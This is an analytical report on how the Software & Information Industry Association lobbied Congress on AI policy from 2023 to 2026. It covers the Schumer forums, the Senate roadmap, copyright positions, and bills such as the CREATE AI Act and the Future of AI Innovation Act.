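# The Software &amp; Information Industry Association on AI policy in Congress, from the Schumer forums to 2026

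## SIIA and the Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a US trade association that lobbies for companies that make software or sell information. Its members include academic publishers, financial data suppliers, classroom software makers and owners of some very large online platforms. SIIA counted over 450 member companies in the summer of 2023 and roughly 380 that October. SIIA (2024) reported nearly 400 the following June in comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards.

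SIIA says it is the only association that represents both the companies that develop and deploy AI and the companies that create the information AI systems run on. In June 2023 comments on AI accountability to another Commerce Department agency, SIIA (2023) cited Google, Meta, Adobe and RELX as members that had led on responsible AI. RELX owns the scientific publisher Elsevier and the legal database LexisNexis, and the interests of such a company do not always match Google's.

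Chris Mohr and Paul Lekas did most of the talking on AI for SIIA. Mohr, the president, joined in 2015 and spoke on copyright. Lekas, the senior vice president for global public policy, spoke on nearly everything else. He had earlier led work on AI policy for the US government, according to SIIA's staff page.

### How a bill becomes law, and how a program gets money

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, the House or Senate refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it to the full chamber, but it usually does nothing. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. Each Congress lasts two years. The 118th Congress, which sat during the events below, ended in January 2025, and every bill it had not enacted lapsed. To revive a lapsed bill, a sponsor must reintroduce it and start the process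 again.

Congress authorizes and funds federal programs in separate laws. An authorization creates or permits a program, often with a suggested sum. An appropriation provides the money, normally a year at a time. Congress can authorize a large sum for a program and then appropriate little or nothing, and a good deal of SIIA's lobbying concerned that gap.

### Schumer's framework and the nine forums

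On 21 June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, set out a plan for AI legislation, the SAFE Innovation Framework, in a speech at a Washington think tank (transcribed in CSIS, 2023). SAFE stands for security (of the country and of its workforce), accountability, protecting democratic foundations, and explainability, meaning that users should be able to find out why a system gave a particular answer. Innovation was to be the "North Star". The framework contained no bill text, and many of its points were questions, such as how much federal spending AI needed.

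The second half of Schumer's plan was a series of forums in which experts with opposing views would debate one another around a table while senators listened. He argued that ordinary hearings, in which each senator gets five minutes for questions, were too slow for a subject on which Congress had almost no history. The committees would still write the bills. Schumer convened the forums with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

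Nine forums followed between September and December. The table draws on Miller's (2023) running record, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, and on the first forum's participant list in VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Participants | Industry associations present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session | 22 | Motion Picture Association; Aerospace Industries Association |
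| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | None |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | None |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 | Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) |
| 5 | 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 | None |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Consumer Technology Association |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | Motion Picture Association; National Association of Broadcasters; News/Media Alliance |
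| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | None |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | Aerospace Industries Association |

The first forum drew the most attention and anger. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates were on the guest list, more than 65 senators came, and the organizers barred the press and the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Michigan Public (2023) that senators were "to sit there and ask no questions". Senator Josh Hawley called the event "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, said it was the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities" (Lazzaro, 2023, *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*).

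The first and ninth forums were weighted toward industry. Miller put the share of well-known technology company figures at the first at around 60 percent, and the ninth had two civil liberties groups and one union among defense and technology firms. The forums in between were more mixed. Of the 108 participants in the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (a category that included unions and think tanks), and 14 from universities. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended the fourth forum, disliked the balance of the first but welcomed the wider range of voices afterwards.

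The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who later attended the second forum, told VentureBeat that people speak more directly in private but nobody can then hold them to what they said. Some participants published written statements, and Schumer's office released opening and closing remarks, but the public had to rely largely on what participants chose to tell reporters about the discussions.

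### Where SIIA was

SIIA is not on the published participant list for any of the nine forums. VentureBeat published its list for the first forum before the event, so a late change is possible, but the list has 22 names, matching Miller's count of participants.

A search found no SIIA statement from 2023 on the forums or the SAFE framework. By contrast, BSA, which represents business software companies, welcomed Schumer's framework and offered its help, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2023) responded on the day of the speech. BSA and ITI also testified at a public Senate hearing the day before the first forum (Hendrix, 2023). Nine days after the first forum, SIIA (2023) sent a twelve-page letter on AI to Senator Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the Senate health and education committee, that did not mention the forums. The earliest SIIA comment found on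 the forums is from October 2024, when SIIA joined a letter that praised the series and asked for another forum, on education.

Little can be concluded from this, because lobbyists do much of their work in private conversations with staff, and several companies that SIIA had named as members had their own seats at the forums. The chief executives of Google and Meta were on the list for the first forum. Google sent a representative to the fourth, and Google, Meta and Adobe took part in the fifth.

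### The Blueprint

SIIA put its views to Congress in writing in 2023. On 16 May, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI at which Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with calls for a new regulatory agency. In a statement on the hearing, Lekas worried that "hype around generative AI" would distract Congress from more pressing matters. SIIA asked for full funding of research programs that Congress had already authorized, enough money for agencies to oversee high-risk systems, and guardrails only for the riskiest uses.

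In July the association expanded this into a white paper, SIIA's *Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI*. It has six steps.

SIIA wanted a risk-based approach, in which the requirements for a system increase with the harm its use could cause. It held that every developer, even of a harmless product, should follow good practice in testing and documentation, with protection for trade secrets. For most systems, self-assessment and transparency would be enough.

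The second step is a federal law defining "high-risk" systems and naming the agencies responsible for them. As a starting point, SIIA offered one member's definition, which covers systems intended for uses that carry "a material risk of significantly harming people or property" or that imperil access to essential services. The Blueprint does not name the member, but SIIA had credited the same wording to Google in its June comments. Google had a large stake in which systems the law would cover. That does not make the definition bad, but a senator's aide might have wanted to know where it came from.

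Under the third step, agencies that already supervise a sector would decide which systems within it count as high-risk and what their makers must do. SIIA listed housing, health, essential utilities, employment, criminal justice, financial services and education. A White House office would coordinate, and Congress would create no new digital regulator. General-purpose systems, which can serve thousands of purposes, would face restrictions only on particular harmful uses. SIIA wrote that regulating them during development would be "a fool's errand" because so many were becoming publicly available, some as open source.

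The remaining recommendations are that Congress should fund agency oversight and AI research, including a proposed National AI Research Resource for academics; that federal law should override state law on AI oversight; and that Congress should leave copyright and patent law unchanged.

### Two systems under the Blueprint

The first example is a program that reads medical scans and flags possible tumors. A missed tumor can kill, so the intended use carries a material risk of significant harm, and health is one of SIIA's listed sectors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would therefore set the rules. It already does so for medical devices that contain AI, which makers cannot sell until the agency reviews and authorizes them. In a submission to the White House science office on 7 July 2023, SIIA (2023) called this perhaps the most robust process yet for government oversight of high-risk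 AI. The program's maker would have to satisfy the FDA before deployment, in addition to meeting the testing and documentation requirements expected of everyone.

SIIA used a spam filter as an example of low risk in its June comments. A mistake sends a message to the wrong folder, so no sector agency would write requirements for it. The developer would test the filter, document it, assess its risks and disclose something about how it works, perhaps under a voluntary industry code. Existing laws on fraud or discrimination would still apply.

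The software that interested many of SIIA's members most falls between these. In the letter to Cassidy, SIIA described an automated essay-scoring system that sends unusual answers to human graders and lets its clients ask for a second score. SIIA said that some uses of AI in education are high-risk and some are not, and that experts in the sector should decide which are. It contrasted this approach with the European Union's draft AI Act, which in its view would presume whole categories of systems to be dangerous regardless of their actual risk.

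In its June comments, SIIA had warned that blanket mandates, including outside audits and government approval before sale, would hold back useful AI, yet the regulator it admired most, the FDA, requires approval before sale. The two positions can be reconciled, since SIIA accepted such approval where a specialist agency had judged the danger great enough and opposed it as a general rule. But this approach leaves the requirements largely up to each agency, and SIIA did not specify what a housing or employment regulator ought to demand. It also saw "no need for additional enforcement authorities". The FDA can already keep an unapproved device off the market, but SIIA did not say what would happen to a company that ignored new requirements in a sector whose regulator has no such power.

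President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, set up a review process for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. SIIA liked the order's focus on national security and public safety but objected that its requirements on companies were "not well calibrated to those risks".

### Copyright, where the members disagree

Developers train AI models on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it under copyright. They generally rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The subject was awkward for SIIA because some of its members own copyrighted works and others want to train on them.

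In the July Blueprint, SIIA stated that fair use covers training "in most cases". Mohr was more careful that month in a statement on a Senate copyright hearing, which said SIIA was confident that the courts could resolve the hard cases. In October, Mohr signed *Comments of the Software & Information Industry Association*, a filing with the US Copyright Office. There SIIA dropped the claim about most cases and wrote "without expressing any opinion on liability" for training. It did not explain the change. The most likely reason is in the filing, where SIIA conceded that its members might not agree on how particular disputes should be decided and limited itself to points on which they did.

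SIIA said that works posted on the internet keep their copyright protection and that developers should respect an owner's decision to keep a work out of generative AI. It wanted licensing encouraged, partly because licensing gives developers better data. It also said that firms selling copies of other people's works for training face legal risk, however the courts rule on the training itself. SIIA warned against a broad exemption for data mining like Singapore's, a position that a group representing only developers would be unlikely to take. However, it considered new legislation premature and opposed any special duty under copyright law to disclose training data.

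A month later the seventh forum took up the same questions. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told Miller that AI companies had scraped almost all the news content on the web, and that nobody could establish the full extent because the companies did not disclose what they had used. SIIA argued in its filing that a copyright owner who sues can obtain the records through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and that nothing showed this had failed. But discovery helps only those who have already sued, and Schleuss was describing publishers who could not tell what had been taken. SIIA did acknowledge that transparency rules adopted for other reasons, such as detecting bias, might sometimes give an owner the information.

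The most heated dispute at the forum was over a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, which SIIA's filing did not address. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wanted such a right, while the Motion Picture Association wanted stronger free-speech protections before it would support a draft bill to create one. The studios also objected to compulsory "made with AI" labels on film scenes. SIIA's position on labels was close to theirs, as it had found no copyright reason for them outside the registration process.

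Majority Leader Schumer drew a different lesson from the afternoon, concluding in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) that Congress "must create and enforce protections for creators", possibly including a way to see what data AI systems use.

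## The Senate roadmap of May 2024 and the bills SIIA backed

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, the four senators who had run the forums, published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Their 31-page report, addressed to the Senate's committees, became known as the Senate roadmap. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted over 80 recommendations, none of which was a bill. Schumer said the report was meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees' work, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*.

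### What the senators recommended

The roadmap's clearest recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI innovation outside defense to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure the senators took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal advisory body. They asked the Appropriations Committee to help write an emergency spending bill to reach that level. Their priorities included the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the CREATE AI Act would authorize, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new office at NIST that studied how to test AI systems.

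The Senate roadmap supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed issues the law should cover, including consent, data security and companies that trade in personal data.

On most other subjects, the senators asked committees to "consider" or "explore". They left open whether the law should do more to hold developers liable for harm, whether developers should have to disclose their training data, and when a model should need evaluation before release. They asked committees to develop a framework for deciding "when, or if" export controls should apply to powerful AI systems. The roadmap makes no recommendation on overriding state AI laws with federal law, which was one of the six steps in SIIA's 2023 Blueprint.

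The senators and SIIA both called their approach to regulation risk-based, but the Blueprint focused on uses, while the senators asked committees to consider rules based on capabilities, or what a model can do. If a general-purpose model could help someone design a pathogen, a capabilities approach might require testing before anyone used it, whereas the Blueprint would have restricted only the harmful use. The senators also left room for case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses, which is closer to what SIIA wanted.

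### SIIA's response

A search found no SIIA statement from May 2024 on the roadmap. Other trade groups responded the day it was released. BSA (2024) welcomed it, including its call for a privacy law, and CCIA (2024) responded to the spending proposal. SIIA's opinion has to be inferred from letters it sent that autumn, which were complimentary. In October, it told congressional leaders that it was "particularly encouraged" by the working group's efforts.

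Earlier that month SIIA had signed the EDSAFE AI Alliance's *Member Briefing on AI in Education* (2024), the joint letter asking for a forum on education. The 28 signatories included the National Parents Union and the National Education Association, a teachers' union. They thanked the senators for the roadmap but complained that the forums had not heard enough from students, parents and educators. They wanted the new forum to cover privacy, civil rights and bias as well as better teaching.

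The letter also warned that a "patchwork" of local efforts "may leave many holes", with some schools getting too little help. The signatories wanted federal money and guidance for states and districts. Technology lobbyists generally use "patchwork" to make a different complaint, that states regulate too much.

### Seven bills in July, nineteen entries in October

The Senate Commerce Committee approved a batch of AI bills on 31 July 2024, and SIIA endorsed seven of them that day. The roadmap had named two of the seven, the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act. The latter would write AISI into law. The Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI Act would support standards for responsible AI. The TEST AI Act would have NIST and the Department of Energy build testbeds, facilities for trying out AI systems under controlled conditions. The Promoting United States Leadership in Standards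 Act would help American companies take part in writing international technical standards. The last two would give students access to AI tools through partnerships with industry and pay for a public awareness campaign.

As SIIA described them, none of the seven bills would have required an AI company to do anything. SIIA's July statement and its longer October list both omit the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, which came out of the same committee and was sponsored by Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. SIIA gave no reason for the omission in either document.

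On 29 October Mohr wrote to the four party leaders in Congress about the weeks remaining after the November election. The list of bills to pass in SIIA's *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024) has nineteen entries, some of which cover both a House bill and its Senate counterpart. Seven entries are on research and infrastructure, three on standards, six on literacy, education and the workforce, and three on deepfakes. The list includes all seven bills from July. Among the additions are a bill that would require NIST to record AI flaws in its national database of software vulnerabilities, a bill on AI literacy in schools and a bill on help for small businesses.

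Going by SIIA's descriptions, only two of the nineteen bills would have put a new legal duty on anyone outside government. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue individuals who create or distribute AI-generated intimate images of them without consent. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require disclaimers on political advertisements made substantially with AI. Neither bill targets companies that build AI models, and SIIA praised the DEFIANCE Act partly for its balanced treatment of intermediaries, such as the platforms that carry the images.

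Congress appears to have passed none of the nineteen into law in its own right before its term ended.

### Putting the AI Safety Institute into law

SIIA put the Future of AI Innovation Act and its House counterpart, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, at the top of the October list and said it would accept either. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young had introduced the Senate bill in April 2024 with John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn. SIIA endorsed the bill that month, a month before the roadmap, and noted that SIIA itself belonged to the consortium of outside organizations that advised AISI.

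AISI already existed, but the executive branch had created it, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose. The committee's version of the bill, printed as the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), would have required an institute within NIST, with a mission to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems.

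A developer could give the institute information about a model, and the institute would use that and public information to assess it. Anything the developer marked confidential would be exempt from public records requests. The institute would also study whether existing tests work, write guidelines on detecting AI-generated content, and support red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A separate program run with the Department of Energy would let companies submit foundation models for testing. It would give priority to security vulnerabilities, including dangers from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers could decline to take part, and under one clause the bill gives the institute's director no new enforcement authority.

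The committee had also narrowed the institute's listed functions. It dropped two that were in the bill as introduced: voluntary guidelines on keeping AI systems from violating privacy and other rights, and methods for agencies to track incidents in which AI caused harm. The rewritten list is not exhaustive, so the institute might still have done this work, but Congress would no longer have directed it to.

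SIIA wanted the institute written into law partly to compete with Britain, which had set up and funded its own. According to SIIA, NIST was paying for AISI out of other resources, and the United States would come to rely on British testing of American companies' models. SIIA also argued that legislation would let Congress define the institute's job and supervise it. It wanted a single body to deal with developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and to pass on guidance from national security agencies.

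The argument about money was sound, but the bill would have done little about funding because the section creating the institute specifies no amount. SIIA also asked for an appropriation but did not say how much AISI should get.

SIIA reported that in October it joined more than 60 organizations in calling for AISI to be authorized, in a letter from ITI and ARI (2024). ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group outside the industry that also applauded the roadmap.

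### Would the bill have preempted state law?

SIIA also argued in the October letter that authorizing the institute was essential to "preempt state legislation", which might otherwise bring onerous regulation and liability that would "kneecap AI innovation". It mentioned California as a likely source of such legislation.

Congress can preempt, or displace, state law with an express clause. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law because the two conflict or because Congress has taken over the whole field. The bill's provisions on the institute, its testbeds, international standards and prize competitions contain no express preemption clause, and they don't appear to conflict with state law. If California required developers to test their models and the federal institute offered voluntary tests, a developer could comply with the California law whether or not it used the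 institute.

SIIA's "preempt" therefore makes sense only in the everyday meaning of getting in first. SIIA would presumably be hoping that state legislators hold back once they see a competent federal body at work. That might persuade legislators who worried mainly that nobody in government understood the technology, but it would be less likely to persuade those who wanted binding rules, which the institute could not make. A state could even make the institute's voluntary guidelines compulsory. Demand Progress' *Statement on Sen. Schumer’s AI Roadmap* had already argued the opposite, that weak federal guidelines made it necessary for the states to lead.

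TechNet (2024), a group of technology executives, addressed federal preemption more directly than SIIA. Its year-end letter to congressional leaders had a section headed "Federal Preemption" and reported that the number of state AI bills TechNet was tracking had risen from 69 in 2023 to 473 by the end of October 2024. SIIA's October letter did not recommend any bill that would override state rules.

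### The bill since 2024

The Commerce Committee had approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in July, MeriTalk reported, but Cantwell did not formally report it to the full Senate until 18 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended. The bill then lapsed, and AGORA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct.

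In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The same four senators reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026, and it would now authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026).

SIIA endorsed the bill again in 2026. Lekas's statement, in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), reuses much of what he had said in April 2024. In 2024 he had praised the bill for serving "democratic values including safety, security and responsibility". The 2026 statement omits that phrase and does not contain the word "safety". It has more on national security and on promoting American technology abroad. Lekas also made his complaint about resources more specific, saying that the British institute had ten times the staff and funding.

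The new bill, S. 3952, went to the Commerce Committee. PolicyRisk's bill tracker page, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, still listed it as "Introduced" in September 2026. CAISI also has a section in a much broader House proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which was a discussion draft in June 2026. More than two years after SIIA first endorsed the idea, Congress does not appear to have put the institute into law.

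### The bill SIIA opposed

In October 2024, SIIA asked Congress to avoid one bill, the ENFORCE Act, which would have allowed the Commerce Department to bring AI models under the Export Administration Regulations. Those rules require companies to get a license before sending certain goods and technology abroad. The bill's sponsors, led by Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, wanted the department to have clear authority to keep powerful American AI from strengthening China's military.

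SIIA said it shared the bill's goals but had "grave concerns" about the method. Licensing could slow American developers and give foreign competitors an advantage, because buyers who were denied an American model might turn to a foreign one. SIIA wanted Congress to give AISI time to work out a more nuanced approach to dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses.

The point about competitors is strongest if foreign models are nearly as good as American ones, because a license requirement would then cost American companies sales and deny an adversary little. The controls achieve more if American models are well ahead. The suggestion to wait for AISI is weaker. SIIA told Congress in the same letter that AISI lacked money and legal standing, and the bill SIIA wanted passed would have given the institute no power to stop an export. AISI could have advised on which models were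 dangerous, but someone else would still have needed the authority to act on the advice.

People outside the industry also disagreed about the roadmap's support for export controls. Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, told Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, that she was encouraged that the senators had included them. In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, a collection of reactions by Miller and Hendrix (2024), Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, called new export control powers one of the roadmap's "negative pieces".

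### The roadmap and the letter compared

| Subject | Senate roadmap, May 2024 | SIIA's letter, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money | At least $32 billion a year outside defense | More money, above all for AISI and the NAIRR; no total |
| CREATE AI Act | Pass and fund it | Pass and fund it |
| AISI | Fund it | Authorize it in law and fund it |
| Privacy | Strong, comprehensive federal law | Not mentioned |
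| High-risk uses | Case-by-case requirements if necessary | Not mentioned |
| Liability | Consider whether new standards are needed | Supported for intimate deepfakes; state liability rules a threat to innovation |
| Export controls on AI models | Framework for deciding when, or if, to impose them | No legislation; wait for AISI |
| State AI laws | No recommendation | A federal institute would help "preempt" them |

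The senators and SIIA agree on most of what government should pay for. They differ more on what companies should have to do, where the senators left open questions that SIIA mostly did not raise.

SIIA's letter dealt with AI bills, and a general privacy law covers much more than AI, so leaving one out does not prove that SIIA opposed it. But BSA had mentioned the subject when it welcomed the roadmap. The omission of high-risk uses is more surprising because SIIA's own Blueprint included them. SIIA said that "many" of the October bills matched the Blueprint, which is fair for research and standards. It may have left out the rest of the Blueprint because it was choosing bills that could pass within two months.

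### Do the critics' objections apply to SIIA?

Industry welcomed the roadmap, but most advocacy groups criticized it. Miller and Hendrix found civil society reactions "almost uniformly negative". IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, as did Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which was glad it didn't call for a single AI regulator. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation thought the senators had avoided Europe's mistake of regulating too strictly. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, liked the roadmap's support for a privacy law but thought it contained too little on competition and oversight.

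Critics most often objected that the senators had been specific about spending but vague about protection. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had attended the first forum, told Roll Call that the plan was "scant on details, especially the guardrails". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed to errors in software that screens tenants and job applicants, and objected that the roadmap merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about bias. According to Frazier, Schumer answered that the roadmap was meant to inform the committees, which he hoped would produce bills the Senate could pass that year.

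This objection applies more strongly to SIIA's list. The senators at least asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and to give regulators the information they need to enforce it. SIIA's October letter contains no bill on discrimination in housing, hiring or lending, and does not discuss bias, although the education letter SIIA had signed four weeks earlier did. SIIA had argued in 2023 that existing civil rights law already covers these decisions, but that does not help a rejected tenant who cannot know that software made the mistake.

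Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also warned that the $32 billion could consolidate power among the large firms that own AI infrastructure. This criticism applies less to SIIA's request, because SIIA named no such sum and its two priorities were a public testing body and a resource for academic researchers. But the request did not address market concentration, and several of the bills SIIA backed rely on partnerships with private companies.

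Kak and West called the forums a "stalling tactic". SIIA did better than the senators on this count, because it named particular bills and asked Congress to pass them within two months. The bills were mild, but some of the roadmap's harshest critics wanted them too. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had written that the roadmap "completely misses the mark" on governing AI in the public interest. That November, her institute, SIIA and nine other groups signed a letter urging Congress to finish work on the bipartisan AI bills that had already cleared committee (SIIA, 2024).

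## The CREATE AI Act and the National AI Research Resource

SIIA wrote or signed at least five letters to Congress in 2024 supporting the CREATE AI Act. The bill would give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, which already existed as a pilot.

### The problem and the pilot

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of data, which big technology companies can afford but university laboratories usually can't. The NAIRR is meant to be a shared national pool of computing power, data and tools that researchers apply to use, much as astronomers apply for time on a telescope.

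A 2020 law created a federal task force to design the National AI Research Resource. In January 2023 the task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or roughly $430 million a year.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, started a two-year pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. The pilot had made 150 awards by November 2024. By September 2025, it had connected more than 400 research teams with computing and data, with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. The pilot continued after President Trump revoked Biden's order, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

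The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF began turning it into a lasting program and in September announced a center to run it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for this work (Bruch, 2026). The money pays for operations, not for buying computers. Government Executive (2026) described the NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. But no law required NSF's decision, and a later administration could reverse it.

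### What the bill would do

The rules below come from the *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, as introduced in the House. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) describes the bill as similar to the 2023 version, with one key addition.

NSF would have a year to establish the NAIRR. An office inside NSF, with at least three full-time employees, would choose a nongovernmental organization to operate the resource. The office would review the operator every year and could replace it. A committee of federal agencies, led by the director of the White House science office, would help choose the operator, approve its plans and review the budget.

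The operator would provide computing power, some of it from commercial cloud companies, along with datasets, training and a way to query existing AI models. It would also work with NIST to help researchers get access to testbeds.

Researchers, educators and students could apply if they were based in the United States and belonged to an American university, nonprofit, federal agency or federally funded research center. People at small businesses could apply only if the business had received federal agency funding, such as a small business research grant. NSF and the White House science office could jointly admit other kinds of organization. The bill excludes anyone working for certain foreign governments, including China's.

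The operator would have to give a "significant percentage" of each year's computing power to projects focused mainly on privacy, ethics, safety, security or the trustworthiness of AI, or on other topics that show a project is in the public interest. Those projects would also get priority when demand exceeded supply. The bill does not define "significant percentage", and "public interest" could cover a good deal of medical or environmental research. The operator would have to offer some access free and could charge for more.

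The bill sets no funding amount. It makes the NAIRR's services "subject to the availability of appropriations", lets agencies contribute funds or equipment, and allows private donations of cash, services and property. Congress could therefore pass it and still leave the NAIRR dependent on what agencies and companies chose to give. Senator Heinrich put $30 million for the NAIRR into a spending bill for fiscal year 2025, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. That was about 7 percent of the task force's yearly average, and Congress did not enact that spending bill.

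### SIIA's argument in February 2024

On 5 February 2024, SIIA (2024) wrote to the House Science Committee in support of the 2023 bill. Lekas signed the letter with Anton van Seventer, SIIA's counsel for privacy and data policy.

SIIA began with cost, citing an estimate that training a model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could cost as much as $4 million. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and the leading models of 2024 cost far more, so SIIA understated the problem. The CREATE AI Act addresses this problem well for universities, because their researchers and students are eligible and some access would be free.

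SIIA also said the NAIRR would give "startups, smaller AI developers and researchers" the tools they needed. The bill does much less for startups than that implies. A two-person company funded entirely by venture capital would not qualify unless officials created a new category for it. If the same company won a federal research grant, its researchers could apply, but they would compete with universities. Building a commercial product would also be a poor fit, because the resource's primary purpose must be research. SIIA cited a line from the task force's report to support its claim, but that line is about expanding access for "AI researchers and students" and does not mention startups.

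The eligibility rules partly support SIIA's argument about American leadership. They keep the benefits with people working in the United States, and a country that trains more AI researchers will probably do better at AI. But the large companies that build the most capable models could not use the NAIRR, so any effect on their lead over foreign rivals would be indirect and slow.

On democratic values, SIIA argued that the NAIRR would help government and industry agree on standards for ethical AI, in place of "differing standards depending on the developer". The bill would require audits of research done with the resource, and common standards for its data. Those rules would not bind a large developer working on its own computers, so it could continue to follow its own standards. The computing power set aside for work on safety and privacy would have given SIIA a better argument, but the letter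 did not mention it.

SIIA ended the letter by warning that, without legislation from Congress, the pilot would be limited in its resources and in what it could accomplish. The pilot has lasted longer than that warning might suggest, but its budget is still far below the task force's estimate, and the CREATE AI Act alone would not close that gap.

### The autumn campaign

The House Science Committee took up the bill on 11 September 2024, and SIIA (2024) wrote to the committee's leaders that day in support of eight AI bills, with the CREATE AI Act first. Axios (2024) reported that the committee approved nine. SIIA now argued for the NAIRR in a single paragraph, where it no longer mentioned startups or democratic values and said only that the resource would tap potential "beyond the largest AI companies". It also told the committee that the bill would give Congress "meaningful oversight in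 shaping Executive Branch AI priorities", a sensible point to stress to a Republican majority while a Democrat was president.

In the same letter, SIIA asked for appropriations for the proposed AI safety center, but it did not request funding for the NAIRR until October.

On 26 September SIIA joined 13 other organizations in a letter to the House's Republican speaker and Democratic minority leader. TechNet's *The Legislation Codifies the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* shows that TechNet led the effort. The signatories included CCIA, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Federation of American Scientists. They noted that the bill had 67 House cosponsors and asked for a vote on it, either alone or as part of a must-pass bill. Their argument again included startups, along with community colleges and smaller public universities.

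China was much more prominent in this letter. The signatories cited a forecast that Chinese spending on AI would pass $38 billion by 2027, nearly 10 percent of the world total. This was a weak basis for urgency, since the same forecast implies that more than 90 percent would be spent outside China. A comparison of the computing power available to university researchers in China and the United States would have been more relevant to this bill.

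SIIA made a different case in November, when it signed a letter the Center for AI Policy had organized. The other signatories included the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, two groups that campaign on the dangers of AI. In its summary of the letter, SIIA said the CREATE AI Act would give researchers the computing power to "analyze AI models and assess their risks", and did not mention startups or China.

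SIIA's emphasis varied with its co-signers as well as its audience. Both joint letters went to congressional leaders, but TechNet's coalition focused mostly on technology and research, while several of the November signatories worried about what AI might do. The November letter's argument matches the legislation most closely, because one of the NAIRR's stated purposes is to support the testing and evaluation of AI systems, and the priority rules favor safety research. But the bill would not require any company to let outside researchers examine its model.

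These arguments are compatible, but the NAIRR would have limited computing power. Computing time given to a startup would not be available to a researcher looking for dangerous flaws in a model, and SIIA never said which should have priority.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July and the House Science Committee approved it in September, before the November letter. Neither full chamber passed it, and it lapsed in January 2025.

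### The bill's return

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill in the House on 26 March 2025 as H.R. 2385. It stayed in committee for fifteen months. Senators Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Cory Booker introduced a Senate version, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026. Schumer later joined as a cosponsor, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). Its summary gives essentially the same rule for small businesses as the House bill.

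On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 to 0. Members replaced the text with a version that made technical changes, and added a requirement that the NAIRR's resources be interoperable (able to work with one another).

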